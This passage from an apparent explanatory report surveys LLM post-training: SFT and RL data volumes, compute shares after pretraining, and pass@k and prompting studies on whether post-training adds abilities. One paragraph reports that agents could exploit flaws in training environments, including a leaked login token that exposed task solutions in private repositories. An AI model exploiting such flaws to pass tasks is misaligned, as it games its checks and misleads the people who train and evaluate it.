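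| | Order of stages | SFT data | Main source of SFT responses | How the developer combined skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | SFT, RL, SFT, RL | 804,745 examples in the second SFT stage | DeepSeek's own models | Mixed training |
| DeepSeek-V4 | SFT, RL, distillation | No count published | Not specified | On-policy distillation |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | SFT, then RL with distillation partway through | About 27 million examples | Other developers' open models | RL in sequence and on-policy distillation |
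| MAI-Thinking-1 | RL, SFT, RL | About a million traces found sufficient for self-distillation | Microsoft's own RL runs | SFT on specialists' traces |
| K2-Horizon (largest model) | RL, merging, SFT | 330 billion tokens of training | DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3 | Merging parameters |

NVIDIA relied most heavily on SFT. Its counts for each domain add up to about 27 million examples, more than 30 times as many as in R1's second SFT stage. They include over ten million general conversations and about five million examples each for mathematics and programming, but only 4,000 that teach the model to refuse unsafe requests. Open models such as GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3 generated nearly all the responses. NVIDIA's model performed best after about one and a half passes through the data.

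The reinforcement learning that followed was short by comparison. Four of its stages, covering instruction following, a mixture of domains, human preferences and long documents, took about 310 steps in total. At 2,048 responses per step, that is roughly 635,000 responses, about an eighth of R1-Zero's total. These stages could be short partly because NVIDIA's teacher models had already gone through long training.

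Yang and colleagues ran the training stages one after another and found that gains in one domain sometimes caused losses in another. They used on-policy distillation to recover these losses, with three earlier versions of the model as teachers. On difficult prompts from ArenaHard, a test of general helpfulness, distillation raised the score from 71.5 to 85.5 in 52 steps, while RLHF had reached 80.7 after 160. The two methods did equally well on creative writing. The comparison is biased toward distillation because one of its teachers had itself been trained with RLHF.

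NVIDIA had already post-trained Nemotron-3-Nano from the same base, which allows a rare comparison of different post-training recipes. The new model scored 87.2% on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, against 68.3% for the old one, and 82.9% against 71.5% on following instructions. On MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge across many subjects, it gained only 1.5 points and remained behind a similar-sized Qwen model. Yang and colleagues suggest that closing the knowledge gap will take better pretraining. The small gain on MMLU-Pro fits the origin claim for knowledge, while the programming result shows how much skill a developer can miss with a weaker recipe. The two recipes differ in too many ways to attribute the gains to the amount of data.

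Microsoft took nearly the opposite approach. It pretrained on 30 trillion tokens without adding text generated by language models, tried to remove such text from the data it collected, and didn't distill from other developers' models. It then started reinforcement learning from a model that, according to Microsoft AI, had never been trained on a reasoning trace, which makes this a cleaner version of the R1-Zero experiment. The final model scored 97.0% on AIME 2025, so a model can reach that score without human-written solutions or another developer's reasoning model.

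The long reinforcement learning runs sometimes collapsed because of small numerical errors. To recover, Microsoft collected successful attempts from the run, fine-tuned an earlier checkpoint on them, and resumed reinforcement learning from there. It used the same method, called self-distillation, to carry progress over to newer base models. Microsoft found that on the order of a million attempts were enough to train a model that matched the one that had produced them. Much larger sets brought diminishing returns and could narrow the model's range of responses, leaving it less room to explore when reinforcement learning resumed.

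This is the clearest statement about data quantity in the recent reports, and it only partly supports the quantity claim. The plateau came at about a million traces, a thousand times the size of LIMA's dataset. The target was also unusually demanding, since the student model had to reproduce a strong reasoning model and remain suitable for further training. Variety also mattered, as traces from several late checkpoints worked better than traces from the last one alone, but traces from very early checkpoints did lasting damage.

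The K2-Horizon team started reinforcement learning straight after midtraining, which had already included agent sessions. For its largest model, it trained five specialists: one each for search, office work, tool use, and scientific reasoning, and one for both following instructions and admitting ignorance. It then merged them by combining their parameters directly, which takes a few minutes. The merged model kept most of the specialists' gains. It also improved from 37.8% to 46.1% on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, although none of the specialists had been trained for that.

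SFT came last, to fill gaps found in testing. In this stage, the largest model trained on 330 billion tokens, about 77 times as many as in R1's second SFT dataset. The first 280 billion came from sessions that the K2-Horizon team had not filtered for correctness, and the last 50 billion came only from successful ones. The team's two mid-sized models had no reinforcement learning and got 270 billion tokens of SFT instead. These totals count repeated use of the same data, and long agent sessions inflate them. For instance, about 84% of the tokens in the search specialist's sessions came from search tool results.

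### Many attempts at few problems

The large numbers in these reports are mostly counts of attempts and solutions, and the sets of problems are often small. NVIDIA's 4.2 million SFT examples for competitive programming came from about 165,000 distinct prompts, or roughly 25 solutions per prompt. For reinforcement learning on programming, NVIDIA used 3,500 problems. K2-Horizon's office-work specialist trained on 5,600 tasks, its reasoning specialist on 7,500 and its instruction specialist on 15,000. Its tool-use specialist made 128 attempts at each task in a batch.

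Developers reached these small sets by discarding problems that a model could already solve. To get its 3,500 programming problems, NVIDIA removed every problem that GPT-OSS-120B solved in all eight attempts. The K2-Horizon team removed reasoning problems that its own model solved at least seven times out of eight, as well as those that were ambiguous or had wrong reference answers, and kept the hardest of the rest. For software tasks, NVIDIA also removed 90% of the problems that its model never solved. Microsoft selected problems during training by having the model make a few attempts at each one and continuing only if the success rate was neither too high nor too low.

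Li and colleagues describe difficulty as relative to the base model, since the same problem can be impossible for one model and too easy for another. A small set of problems chosen this way therefore suits only a particular model at a particular time. The developer needs a larger pool to select from, and must select again throughout training as the model improves. LIMO's developers also selected their 817 problems from a larger pool, but did not repeat the selection during training.

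Developers are less strict about the solutions. Microsoft found that self-distillation worked about as well when it included traces that ended in wrong answers, but it had enough successful traces to use only those. The K2-Horizon team left incorrect sessions in most of its SFT. Similarly, nearly half of the training solutions in s1 were judged wrong. For agents, removing every failure can even be harmful. Li and colleagues warn that cleaned-up sessions leave out the errors and recoveries that a model could learn from.

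Errors in an environment do more damage than errors in a single demonstration, because the model encounters them repeatedly and may learn to exploit them. The K2-Horizon team once gave its agents a login token that accidentally let them find task solutions in private repositories. The team also had to distinguish the model's failures from equipment failures, since counting a crashed workspace as a failed attempt would teach the model to avoid whatever it had been doing. When equipment failed during any attempt in a group, the team discarded the whole group.

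People write comparatively little of the data. Annotators edited examples for R1's starting set of a few thousand, and NVIDIA's general conversations include about 300,000 short answers taken from existing datasets. People still contribute judgments by comparing answers. For example, NVIDIA's RLHF stage used a judge trained with human preference data and took some of its prompts from votes on a public site where people compare chatbots. Much of the remaining human work is building environments, writing criteria and finding faults in the checks.

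NVIDIA reported a small experiment on whether adding a different kind of data helps. It fine-tuned a model on full sessions by software agents, then on the same sessions plus simpler exercises in finding and repairing faulty code. The added data raised the success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, from 48.9% to 49.9% for a single attempt and from 62.8% to 65.2% for the best of four. The single-attempt gain amounts to only five problems. As with the Tulu 3 mixture, the extra examples added a related skill as well as volume, so the experiment doesn't show whether quantity alone helps.

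### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose

In 2022, OpenAI published exact counts for InstructGPT, including the number of prompts in each stage. It has since become much less specific. The GPT-5 system card, released with the model in 2025, lists the sources of training data as public information from the internet, data from partners, and material that users, human trainers and researchers provided or generated. It also states that reinforcement learning taught the models to reason, but it doesn't give the number of demonstrations, comparisons, problems or environments.

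In 2022, Anthropic released a large set of early human comparisons, which NVIDIA later compared with HelpSteer2. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 lists types of data sources, including paid contractors, users who had agreed to share their data, and data Anthropic generated itself. Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 lists SFT, reward modeling and reinforcement learning as the main stages, and says that Google put more computation into reinforcement learning with both checkable rewards and model judges. Neither document gives the size of the post-training datasets.

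These descriptions fit almost any mix of human and synthetic data. They show that the three companies do a good deal of post-training beyond a small set of demonstrations, but outsiders can't tell from them whether a closed model learned from a hundred thousand problems or a hundred million, or how many examples the developer tried and discarded. The open reports are a useful guide to what works, but the developers behind them often had a stronger, already released model to write the solutions, which a company at the frontier lacks.

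## The share of training compute spent after pretraining

Pretraining and post-training can be compared by how much compute each uses, but not by how many examples. Figures published since late 2024 suggest that the share of training compute used after pretraining has grown from almost nothing to a large part of the total. Few of these figures are precise, and they come mainly from DeepSeek, Elon Musk's AI company xAI, and Cursor, which makes a programming tool and trains its own models for it.

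| Model | Date | Compute after pretraining | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 0.2% of the total | Published GPU-hours |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | About as much as pretraining | Company statement without figures |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | More than 10% of the pretraining cost | Company statement, unit not given |
| Composer 1.5 (Cursor) | February 2026 | More than the base model's pretraining | Secondhand account of the announcement |
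| Composer 2 (Cursor) | March 2026 | About 75% of the total, including some further pretraining | Employee's post |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor) | May 2026 | About 85% of the total, including some further pretraining | Secondhand reading of a company chart |

### DeepSeek's figures

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the firmest figures: 2,664,000 GPU-hours for pretraining, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts, and 5,000 for post-training. On DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 GPUs, pretraining would have taken about 54 days and post-training about two and a half hours.

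The 5,000 hours exclude DeepSeek's earlier research and test runs. DeepSeek also distilled some of V3's reasoning ability from a model in the R1 series, and the table omits that model's training. The figure covers the last steps in making V3 but understates the post-training that V3 benefited from.

A year later, in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek wrote that too little post-training compute was a weakness of open models. It put its own post-training budget at more than 10% of the pretraining cost but did not give GPU-hours. If "pretraining cost" means something like the 2.66 million GPU-hours originally spent on pretraining V3, post-training took at least 266,000 hours, over 50 times as many as for V3. But DeepSeek made V3.2 by training an existing model on another 946 billion tokens, and the term could refer to that stage alone. At V3's rate of 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, the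 stage would take about 170,000 hours, and 10% of that is only 17,000. The first reading is more natural because DeepSeek presents the budget as a large expansion.

The Olmo 3 project shows a similar pattern for an open developer. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training their 32-billion-parameter model cost $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour, which implies about 1.4 million GPU-hours. Post-training took about nine days, partly because they ran each stage several times to find good settings. They later extended the reinforcement learning run, which added about 113,000 GPU-hours, or 8% of the original total.

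### Grok 4 and Cursor's Composer models

In its announcement *Grok 4* (2025), xAI said it had run reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs. The Information, a technology news site, reported that xAI had used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning as it had for Grok 3. A chart in the launch video showed roughly equal compute for reinforcement learning and pretraining but had no numbers. xAI also described a "massive data collection effort" to extend its checkable problems beyond mathematics and programming, so it increased data and compute together.

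Cursor's shares are higher still. Cursor scaled reinforcement learning 20 times further for Composer 1.5 on the same pretrained model, according to Plushcap's summary, *Introducing Composer 1.5*. Digital Applied, a marketing agency, reports that post-training used more compute than pretraining the base model. If nearly all of that post-training compute went to reinforcement learning, the previous version's reinforcement learning must have used at least about 5% as much compute as the base model's pretraining.

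Composer 2 and 2.5 both start from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor didn't mention this when it released Composer 2. It became public only after Kimi employees investigated, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). Lee Robinson of Cursor then wrote, in a post quoted by Digital Applied (2026), that only about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model came from the base. Cursor was facing criticism for not mentioning Moonshot's work, so it had a reason to stress its own contribution.

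According to BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5*, Cursor's chart shows 85% of the compute for Composer 2.5 going to Cursor's own training and 7.5% each to Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5. The 85% is an upper limit on the share that Cursor spent on post-training, because Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* also mentions continued pretraining. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* likewise describes a first phase of continued pretraining on code. The newsletter *Model Drop* (2026) oversimplifies by attributing the whole 85% to post-training and reinforcement learning.

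This share also depends on how much compute went into the base model. If a developer spends 85 units of compute on top of a base model that took 15, the share is 85%. If the base model had taken 150 units, the share would be 36%. Cursor's figures therefore don't imply that a company that pretrains its own very large models divides its compute in the same way.

### Why GPU-hours and operations give different shares

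Reinforcement learning's share of compute is much larger when measured in processor time than in arithmetic operations. In pretraining, the text already exists, so a processor can work on thousands of tokens at once. In a rollout, the model has to generate tokens one at a time because each depends on the one before it. For every new token, the processor must read the model's parameters from memory again, and it spends much of its time waiting for them. Generating many rollouts in parallel reduces the waiting, but long rollouts fill up the memory and finish at different times.

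Utilization is the fraction of a processor's peak speed that a job achieves:

operations = GPU-hours × 3,600 × peak operations per second × utilization

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume 15–35% for pretraining and SFT. For reinforcement learning, they give 5–20% in the main text but 1–10% in the appendix, which shows how uncertain these values are.

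Suppose a developer spends a million GPU-hours on pretraining at 25% utilization and another million on reinforcement learning at 5%. An H800, the processor DeepSeek used, can perform up to 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. With H800s, pretraining would use about 8.9 × 10²³ operations and reinforcement learning about 1.8 × 10²³. Reinforcement learning would account for half of the GPU-hours but only 17% of the operations.

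| Utilization in reinforcement learning | Its share of operations, if GPU-hours are equal | Its share of GPU-hours, if operations are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 96% |
| 5% | 17% | 83% |
| 10% | 29% | 71% |
| 20% | 44% | 56% |

xAI's phrase "at pretraining scale" could therefore describe very different amounts of arithmetic. Its prices hint at the size of the gap. For Grok 4 it charged $3 per million tokens that the model reads and $15 per million that it writes. Prices aren't costs, but if the fivefold difference reflects processor time, equal GPU-hours would mean that reinforcement learning took about a sixth of the operations. GPU-hours are the better guide to what a developer paid.

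### Why GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI has not published how GPT-5's training compute was divided between pretraining and post-training. The research group Epoch AI argues in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that GPT-5 very likely took less total compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

Post-training's share of training compute can rise because methods improve, as well as because developers do more post-training. Epoch AI starts from the usual ratio before reasoning models, about 100 units of pretraining to one of post-training, and estimates that the new reasoning methods let a developer cut pretraining roughly tenfold and still get the same performance. In its example, a model that had needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training would now need $20 million and $2 million.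 Post-training's share rises from 1% to 9%, although the developer spends no more on it.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI lacked the time and compute for the experiments this required, and perhaps also enough high-quality post-training data. If data was one of the limits on a leading developer in 2025, that is hard to reconcile with the claim that a thousand examples are enough. But Epoch AI is inferring this from outside the company. The estimated tenfold saving is based on limited data and varies between benchmarks, and the dollar amounts are only illustrative.

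Epoch AI also expected the decline in total compute to be temporary. It cited an estimate that developers could increase this kind of post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1% of pretraining compute would equal it after eight months, and any further tenfold increase would require far more total compute. Partly for this reason, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

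All these shares describe final training runs, which are a small part of what developers spend. Denain and Wu estimate that the final runs of released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. For two Chinese companies over roughly the following year, they estimate 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went on things like experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Some of that was surely work on post-training, but nobody outside the companies knows how much. A developer that has a larger model write demonstrations for a smaller one may record the cost under synthetic data, or not count it toward the smaller model.

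### Whether reinforcement learning compute buys less

Pretraining compute grew about a hundredfold with each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, an essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, notes that GPT-4.5 increased it only tenfold before OpenAI quietly retired the model, and that reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress since. The essay argues that reinforcement learning is a poor substitute for scaling pretraining, based mainly on charts that OpenAI published for its reasoning models o1 and o3.

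o1's accuracy on AIME problems rose from about 20% to 80% when it used 100 times as much compute to answer, or 30 points for each tenfold increase. It rose from about 33% to 66% with 100 times as much reinforcement learning, or 16 to 17 points per tenfold increase. OpenAI's chart for o3 shows the reinforcement learning trend continuing, with accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase, again about 16 points per tenfold increase. On these figures, ten times as much reinforcement learning raises accuracy about as much as letting the model write three times as many tokens. Comparisons of o1 with o3, and of o3 with GPT-5, fit the same rule if each model had ten times as much reinforcement learning as the one before, which is a guess for GPT-5.

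Rough estimates equate a 100-fold increase in pretraining compute, about one GPT generation, with a 1,000-fold increase in the compute used for answering. Reinforcement learning seems to need twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain, so matching one GPT generation would take six of them, a millionfold increase. Early increases added little to total training compute because reinforcement learning started so small. When it used 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raised the total from 1.01 to 1.10 times the pretraining compute. Once the two are equal, the same increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times the pretraining compute.

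The direction of this argument is plausible, since a pass-or-fail score gives the model very little information about a long rollout. The millionfold figure is much weaker, because it extends results from a mathematics competition to general ability and is very sensitive to the ratio between the two slopes. If reinforcement learning needed 1.5 times as many factors of ten instead of twice as many, the figure would fall from a million to about 32,000.

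The comparison also understates the effect of reinforcement learning. A base model can't make good use of very long reasoning, so much of the gain from extra tokens depends on reinforcement learning having taught the model to use them. Even at the estimated rate, the training may be worthwhile, because it happens once, while a model that writes three times as many tokens uses more compute every time someone runs it.

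The gain from a given amount of training compute can also change. xAI reported a sixfold improvement in the compute efficiency of its training, and Khatri and colleagues found that changes in method could raise the ceiling of their fitted curve. Gains can also level off when there are too few suitable problems. During the training of Composer 2.5, Cursor's model began to solve most of its problems, so Cursor selected and created harder ones as training went on. It used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. In one type of task, an agent removes a feature from a working codebase, and the model has to rebuild it so that the original tests pass.

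Overall progress has not slowed, contrary to what the pessimistic argument might suggest. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of benchmarks grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup began roughly when reasoning models appeared, though o1-preview came out only that September. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, reported that the length of software task that models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. These findings are good evidence against a general slowdown, but they can't show how much each unit of reinforcement learning contributed, because developers also improved their pretraining and their methods.

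Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities, although compute remains perhaps the most important resource for research. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and public estimates have typically been too high. Outsiders' estimates for other companies' models may also be too high. Kaplan also published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Two models with the same loss can therefore differ greatly in what they can do after post-training.

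### What spending can reveal about the less-is-more thesis

Developers' budgets are evidence of what they expect to be worthwhile. A company under commercial pressure would have little reason to spend 10% of its pretraining cost on post-training if a thousand demonstrations gave it an equally good product. Companies can misjudge or copy one another, but several increased this spending after seeing results from smaller runs. Their spending counts against the claim that a small set of demonstrations is enough for reasoning and agent work, where most of the new compute went.

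The shares are less useful for judging how much post-training data a model needs, because compute and data can grow separately. A developer can multiply its compute by having the model make more attempts at the same problems, as Khatri and colleagues did. It can also train on a large set of short demonstrations with very little compute.

The share of compute spent after pretraining can't settle whether a model's abilities come from pretraining. Suppose a base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, each 10,000 tokens long. Reinforcement learning then has to generate about ten million tokens to find one success to learn from. Making the solution reliable could take a lot of compute even though the base model could already produce it. By contrast, Raghavendra and colleagues used very little compute to teach a model about a hundred news events that it had never seen.

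The two kinds of training also depend on each other. Rush reports that lowering Composer 2's pretraining loss improved its later performance in reinforcement learning, so some of the gain seen during post-training comes from pretraining. Cursor, which reports the highest share of compute for later training, is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute.

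## Whether post-training adds abilities or makes existing ones easier to reach

To test whether a model's abilities come from pretraining, researchers have tried to get base models to behave like post-trained ones by using a prompt, a very small modification or many repeated attempts. Compute figures can't answer this question because they show only how much computation developers use after pretraining, not whether it gives a model new abilities.

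### Prompting a base model instead of training it

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), Lin, Ravichander and colleagues compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with the chat model Meta had made from it. They had the chat model answer 1,000 questions, always choosing its most probable token. At each position in an answer, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the token the chat model had chosen.

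The base model ranked the post-trained model's token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The two models differed mostly on words of style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry", and they differed less often as an answer went on. For example, once an answer about dogs had opened with "Thank you for asking! The", the base model could name the Chihuahua and give its weight.

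This supports the origin claim for facts, but the method makes it much easier for the base model to match the chat model, because at every position the base model continues text that the chat model wrote. In a 200-token answer, the remaining 7.8% amounts to about 16 places where the base model would probably have written something else, and any one of them could have changed the rest of the answer. Counting tokens also gives a polite opening word the same weight as the digit that makes a calculation right.

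Lin and colleagues then tried to do without fine-tuning. Their method, URIAL, puts 1,011 tokens of general instructions and three example answers before the user's question. The examples are written like a commercial assistant's answers, with a friendly restatement of the question, a numbered list and a short summary. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT graded safety on a separate set of harmful requests.

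| Base model | Average grade with a plain template | With the URIAL prompt | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | Not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B (compressed) | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

The largest model scored slightly higher when prompted with three examples than after the training for which Meta had collected 1.4 million comparisons. However, GPT-4 averaged only 4.80, so the scale barely separated a prompted base model from one of the best commercial models of 2023. As with LIMA, the grades depended heavily on presentation, which is what a model learns from the examples. With or without URIAL, the open models were clearly weaker than OpenAI's at mathematics and programming. Lin and colleagues accept that those skills, and work as an agent, may need fine-tuning.

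They also found that post-training can make a fact harder to reach. When they asked whether Facebook had changed its corporate name, the prompted Mistral base model correctly mentioned Meta, while the developer's fine-tuned version answered that it had not.

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to separate style from reasoning by adjusting only the base model's final layer, which converts the model's internal state into a probability for each token. This reproduced a large part of what alignment training does, especially in making models safer and less toxic, but it was not enough for tasks that require reasoning, such as GSM8K's school mathematics.

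So training for reasoning must change something deeper in the model than its choice of words. But the ability isn't necessarily new, because a small change in an earlier layer might be enough for the base model to use what it has already learned. Vergara-Browne and colleagues raise much the same objection, and see no reason to call only changes to the last layer superficial. When they applied the method to Olmo3-7B, other ways of adapting the model scored higher and needed less information.

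### Measuring adaptation in bits

Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose a measure that covers all such methods. They define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score on it:

C(T_δ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P) ≥ δ }

Here T is a task such as school mathematics, δ is the target score, and P is a program whose length is measured in bits. A program that solved 90% of school mathematics problems without a language model would presumably be very long, because it would need code to interpret English, plan a solution and do the arithmetic. C(T_δ | θ) is the length of the shortest program that reaches the same score when it can use a model's weights, θ, which don't count towards its length. The superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that, for many useful tasks, the shortest program is long without the weights and short with them.

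This puts fine-tuning, adapters and prompts on a single scale. The researchers write each one as a Python script that adapts the model and then answers the test questions. They count everything in the script except standard software libraries.

| Way of adapting the model | What takes up most of the program | Where it gave the best results |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A compressed prompt | Shortest programs |
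| Fine-tuning on a sample | Compressed training examples, which the program uses to train the model | Medium-length programs |
| Adapter | The values of a small set of added weights | Longest programs |

The compression uses the model's own predictions, so text that the model predicts well takes up very few bits. How much a training example adds to the program's length therefore depends mainly on how poorly the model predicts it.

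The three pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K on their own. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%, and one of about 150 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. In English-to-French translation, a program of fewer than 4,000 bits raised Olmo3-7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. The researchers took these models from the end of the first training stage, so the worked solutions in Olmo 3's midtraining can't explain the gains. These results are some of the best evidence for the origin claim.

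Getting the highest possible score from a pretrained model took a far longer program. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, needed about 5 × 10¹⁰ bits (6.2 gigabytes) to reach its best GSM8K score of 58.4%. Olmo3-7B needed about 5 × 10⁶ bits (625 kilobytes) to reach its best score of 67.6%. After post-training, SmolLM3 could reach 82.8%, and programs longer than about a kilobyte hardly improved either model's score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible, while post-training sharply reduces the information needed to get it.

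The gigabyte figure is about 16 bits for each of SmolLM3's parameters, the size of a complete copy of the model, so the program seems to have replaced every weight. A much shorter program may exist. All the measured lengths are upper limits, because no method can calculate the length of the shortest program. The collapse after post-training is also partly an effect of practice. The researchers point out that the developers of both models had included the training data for GSM8K and the instruction-following benchmark in post-training.

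A short program doesn't prove that the model already had the relevant knowledge, either. Raghavendra and colleagues taught Llama 3 a hundred recent news events, which would fit into about 10 kilobytes as short sentences. That would count as a very small adaptation even though the facts were new to the model. Program length is a better measure of prior knowledge for skills such as mathematics, which nobody could explain from scratch in 545 bytes.

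### Lambert's view of post-training

Nathan Lambert, the first author of *Tulu 3*, describes post-training as drawing out abilities that the base model already has, but he criticizes the superficial alignment hypothesis. According to Vergara-Browne and colleagues, he and Raghavendra's group both consider the hypothesis incomplete because scores on many tasks keep rising through a great deal of post-training.

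Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that no one can test the hypothesis without first setting a target score. The same model may need a program of a few hundred bytes to reach 72% and a vastly longer one to reach 90%. This answers the criticism but weakens the hypothesis, because they decline to say how short a program or how high a score would count as confirmation. They and Lambert then hold similar positions. Both accept that most of the ability comes from pretraining, and neither expects a thousand examples to bring out all of it.

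### What repeated attempts reveal about reinforcement learning

Much of the dispute over reinforcement learning concerns a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts. The chance that 256 attempts all fail is 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 7.6%, so pass@256, the chance that at least one succeeds, is about 92%. If reinforcement learning raises the success rate from 1% to 60%, users will notice a large improvement, but pass@256 can rise by only about eight percentage points. A large gain in single-attempt success with little or no gain in pass@256 therefore suggests that training made existing solutions more frequent.

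In practice, researchers collect n attempts, count the c correct ones and calculate the chance that a random selection of k includes at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With two correct answers in ten attempts, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used this measure to compare base models with versions trained by RLVR. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts, in mathematics, programming and problems with images. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics, and tested it on 821 others and on MATH500.

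| Training | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Reinforcement learning nearly tripled the single-attempt score on Omni-MATH but reduced the number of problems the model could solve given enough attempts. With repeated attempts on AIME 2024, the same base model solved 23 of the 30 problems. A version that another group had trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all among those 23. But in a sample of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved one that the base model had missed.

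A base model with hundreds of attempts might guess some of the answers. To check, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. A guessed program is very unlikely to pass all its tests, so guessing can't explain the programming results.

Distillation had a different effect. A Qwen model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's solutions solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts both were given. This counts against the origin claim, at least for that model, because it learned solutions from a stronger teacher that the base model had not found in a large number of attempts. R1 was much larger and had its own pretraining, so the result doesn't show where those solutions first came from.

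The Omni-MATH runs were short compared with those of leading developers. With 128 problems per step and eight attempts at each, 450 steps come to about 460,000 attempts, against roughly 5.3 million for R1-Zero. The researchers found that making 32 attempts per problem instead of eight slightly improved the results at large k, but not enough to match the base model. They did not determine whether much longer training would do so.

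Later small experiments mostly agree. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of lessons from practice, describes a base model that solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts and a trained version that solved 19. The developers canceled a planned longer run as a result, though they acknowledge that they hadn't tested the recipes behind the strongest claims for long training. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looks at 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model answered correctly only after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, but it had already succeeded in 23.5% of single attempts, so these problems were not near the limit of its abilities.

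### Agents and repeated attempts

Mathematics and programming are unusually favorable tests for base models, which have seen a huge amount of both in pretraining. Agent tasks should be harder, because the model has to call tools in a set format and react to what happens. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), from Meta and several universities, ran this test with 14 pairs of base and post-trained models. It gave the base models a light harness, meaning a simple prompt plus software that accepts loosely formatted tool calls.

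The post-trained models did much better when given one attempt, but in most settings the base models had overtaken them by the 128th. The difference was especially large for Google's Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters on WebShop, a simulated online store.

| Share of WebShop tasks, over 128 attempts | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Solved every time | 0.0% | 26.0% |
| Solved sometimes | 87.6% | 30.0% |
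| Never solved | 12.4% | 44.0% |

Post-training made the model reliable on a quarter of the tasks but unable to solve others that it had sometimes solved before. On a test of tool use over several turns, the harness raised the average share of tasks that eight base models solved within 32 attempts from 15% to 49%. Without it, the base models might have seemed to lack the ability, when much of the problem was formatting.

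The comparison somewhat favors the base models, because Oh and colleagues switched off the post-trained models' reasoning mode in their main tests. The developers also haven't fully disclosed how they trained the base models. A developer may include agent sessions in midtraining, as in the K2-Horizon recipe. If so, part of what looks like an ability from pretraining came from data made for agents.

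*KARL* (2026), a project on agents that search for information, reports the opposite result. After three rounds of reinforcement learning, its agent did better with two attempts than the starting model, GLM 4.5 Air, did with 16. *KARL* concludes that the agent had learned to solve problems it previously could not, but 16 attempts are too few to show that. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 44% chance of failing 16 times in a row, so the starting model may already have been able to produce many of the supposedly new solutions.

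### When reinforcement learning produces new solutions

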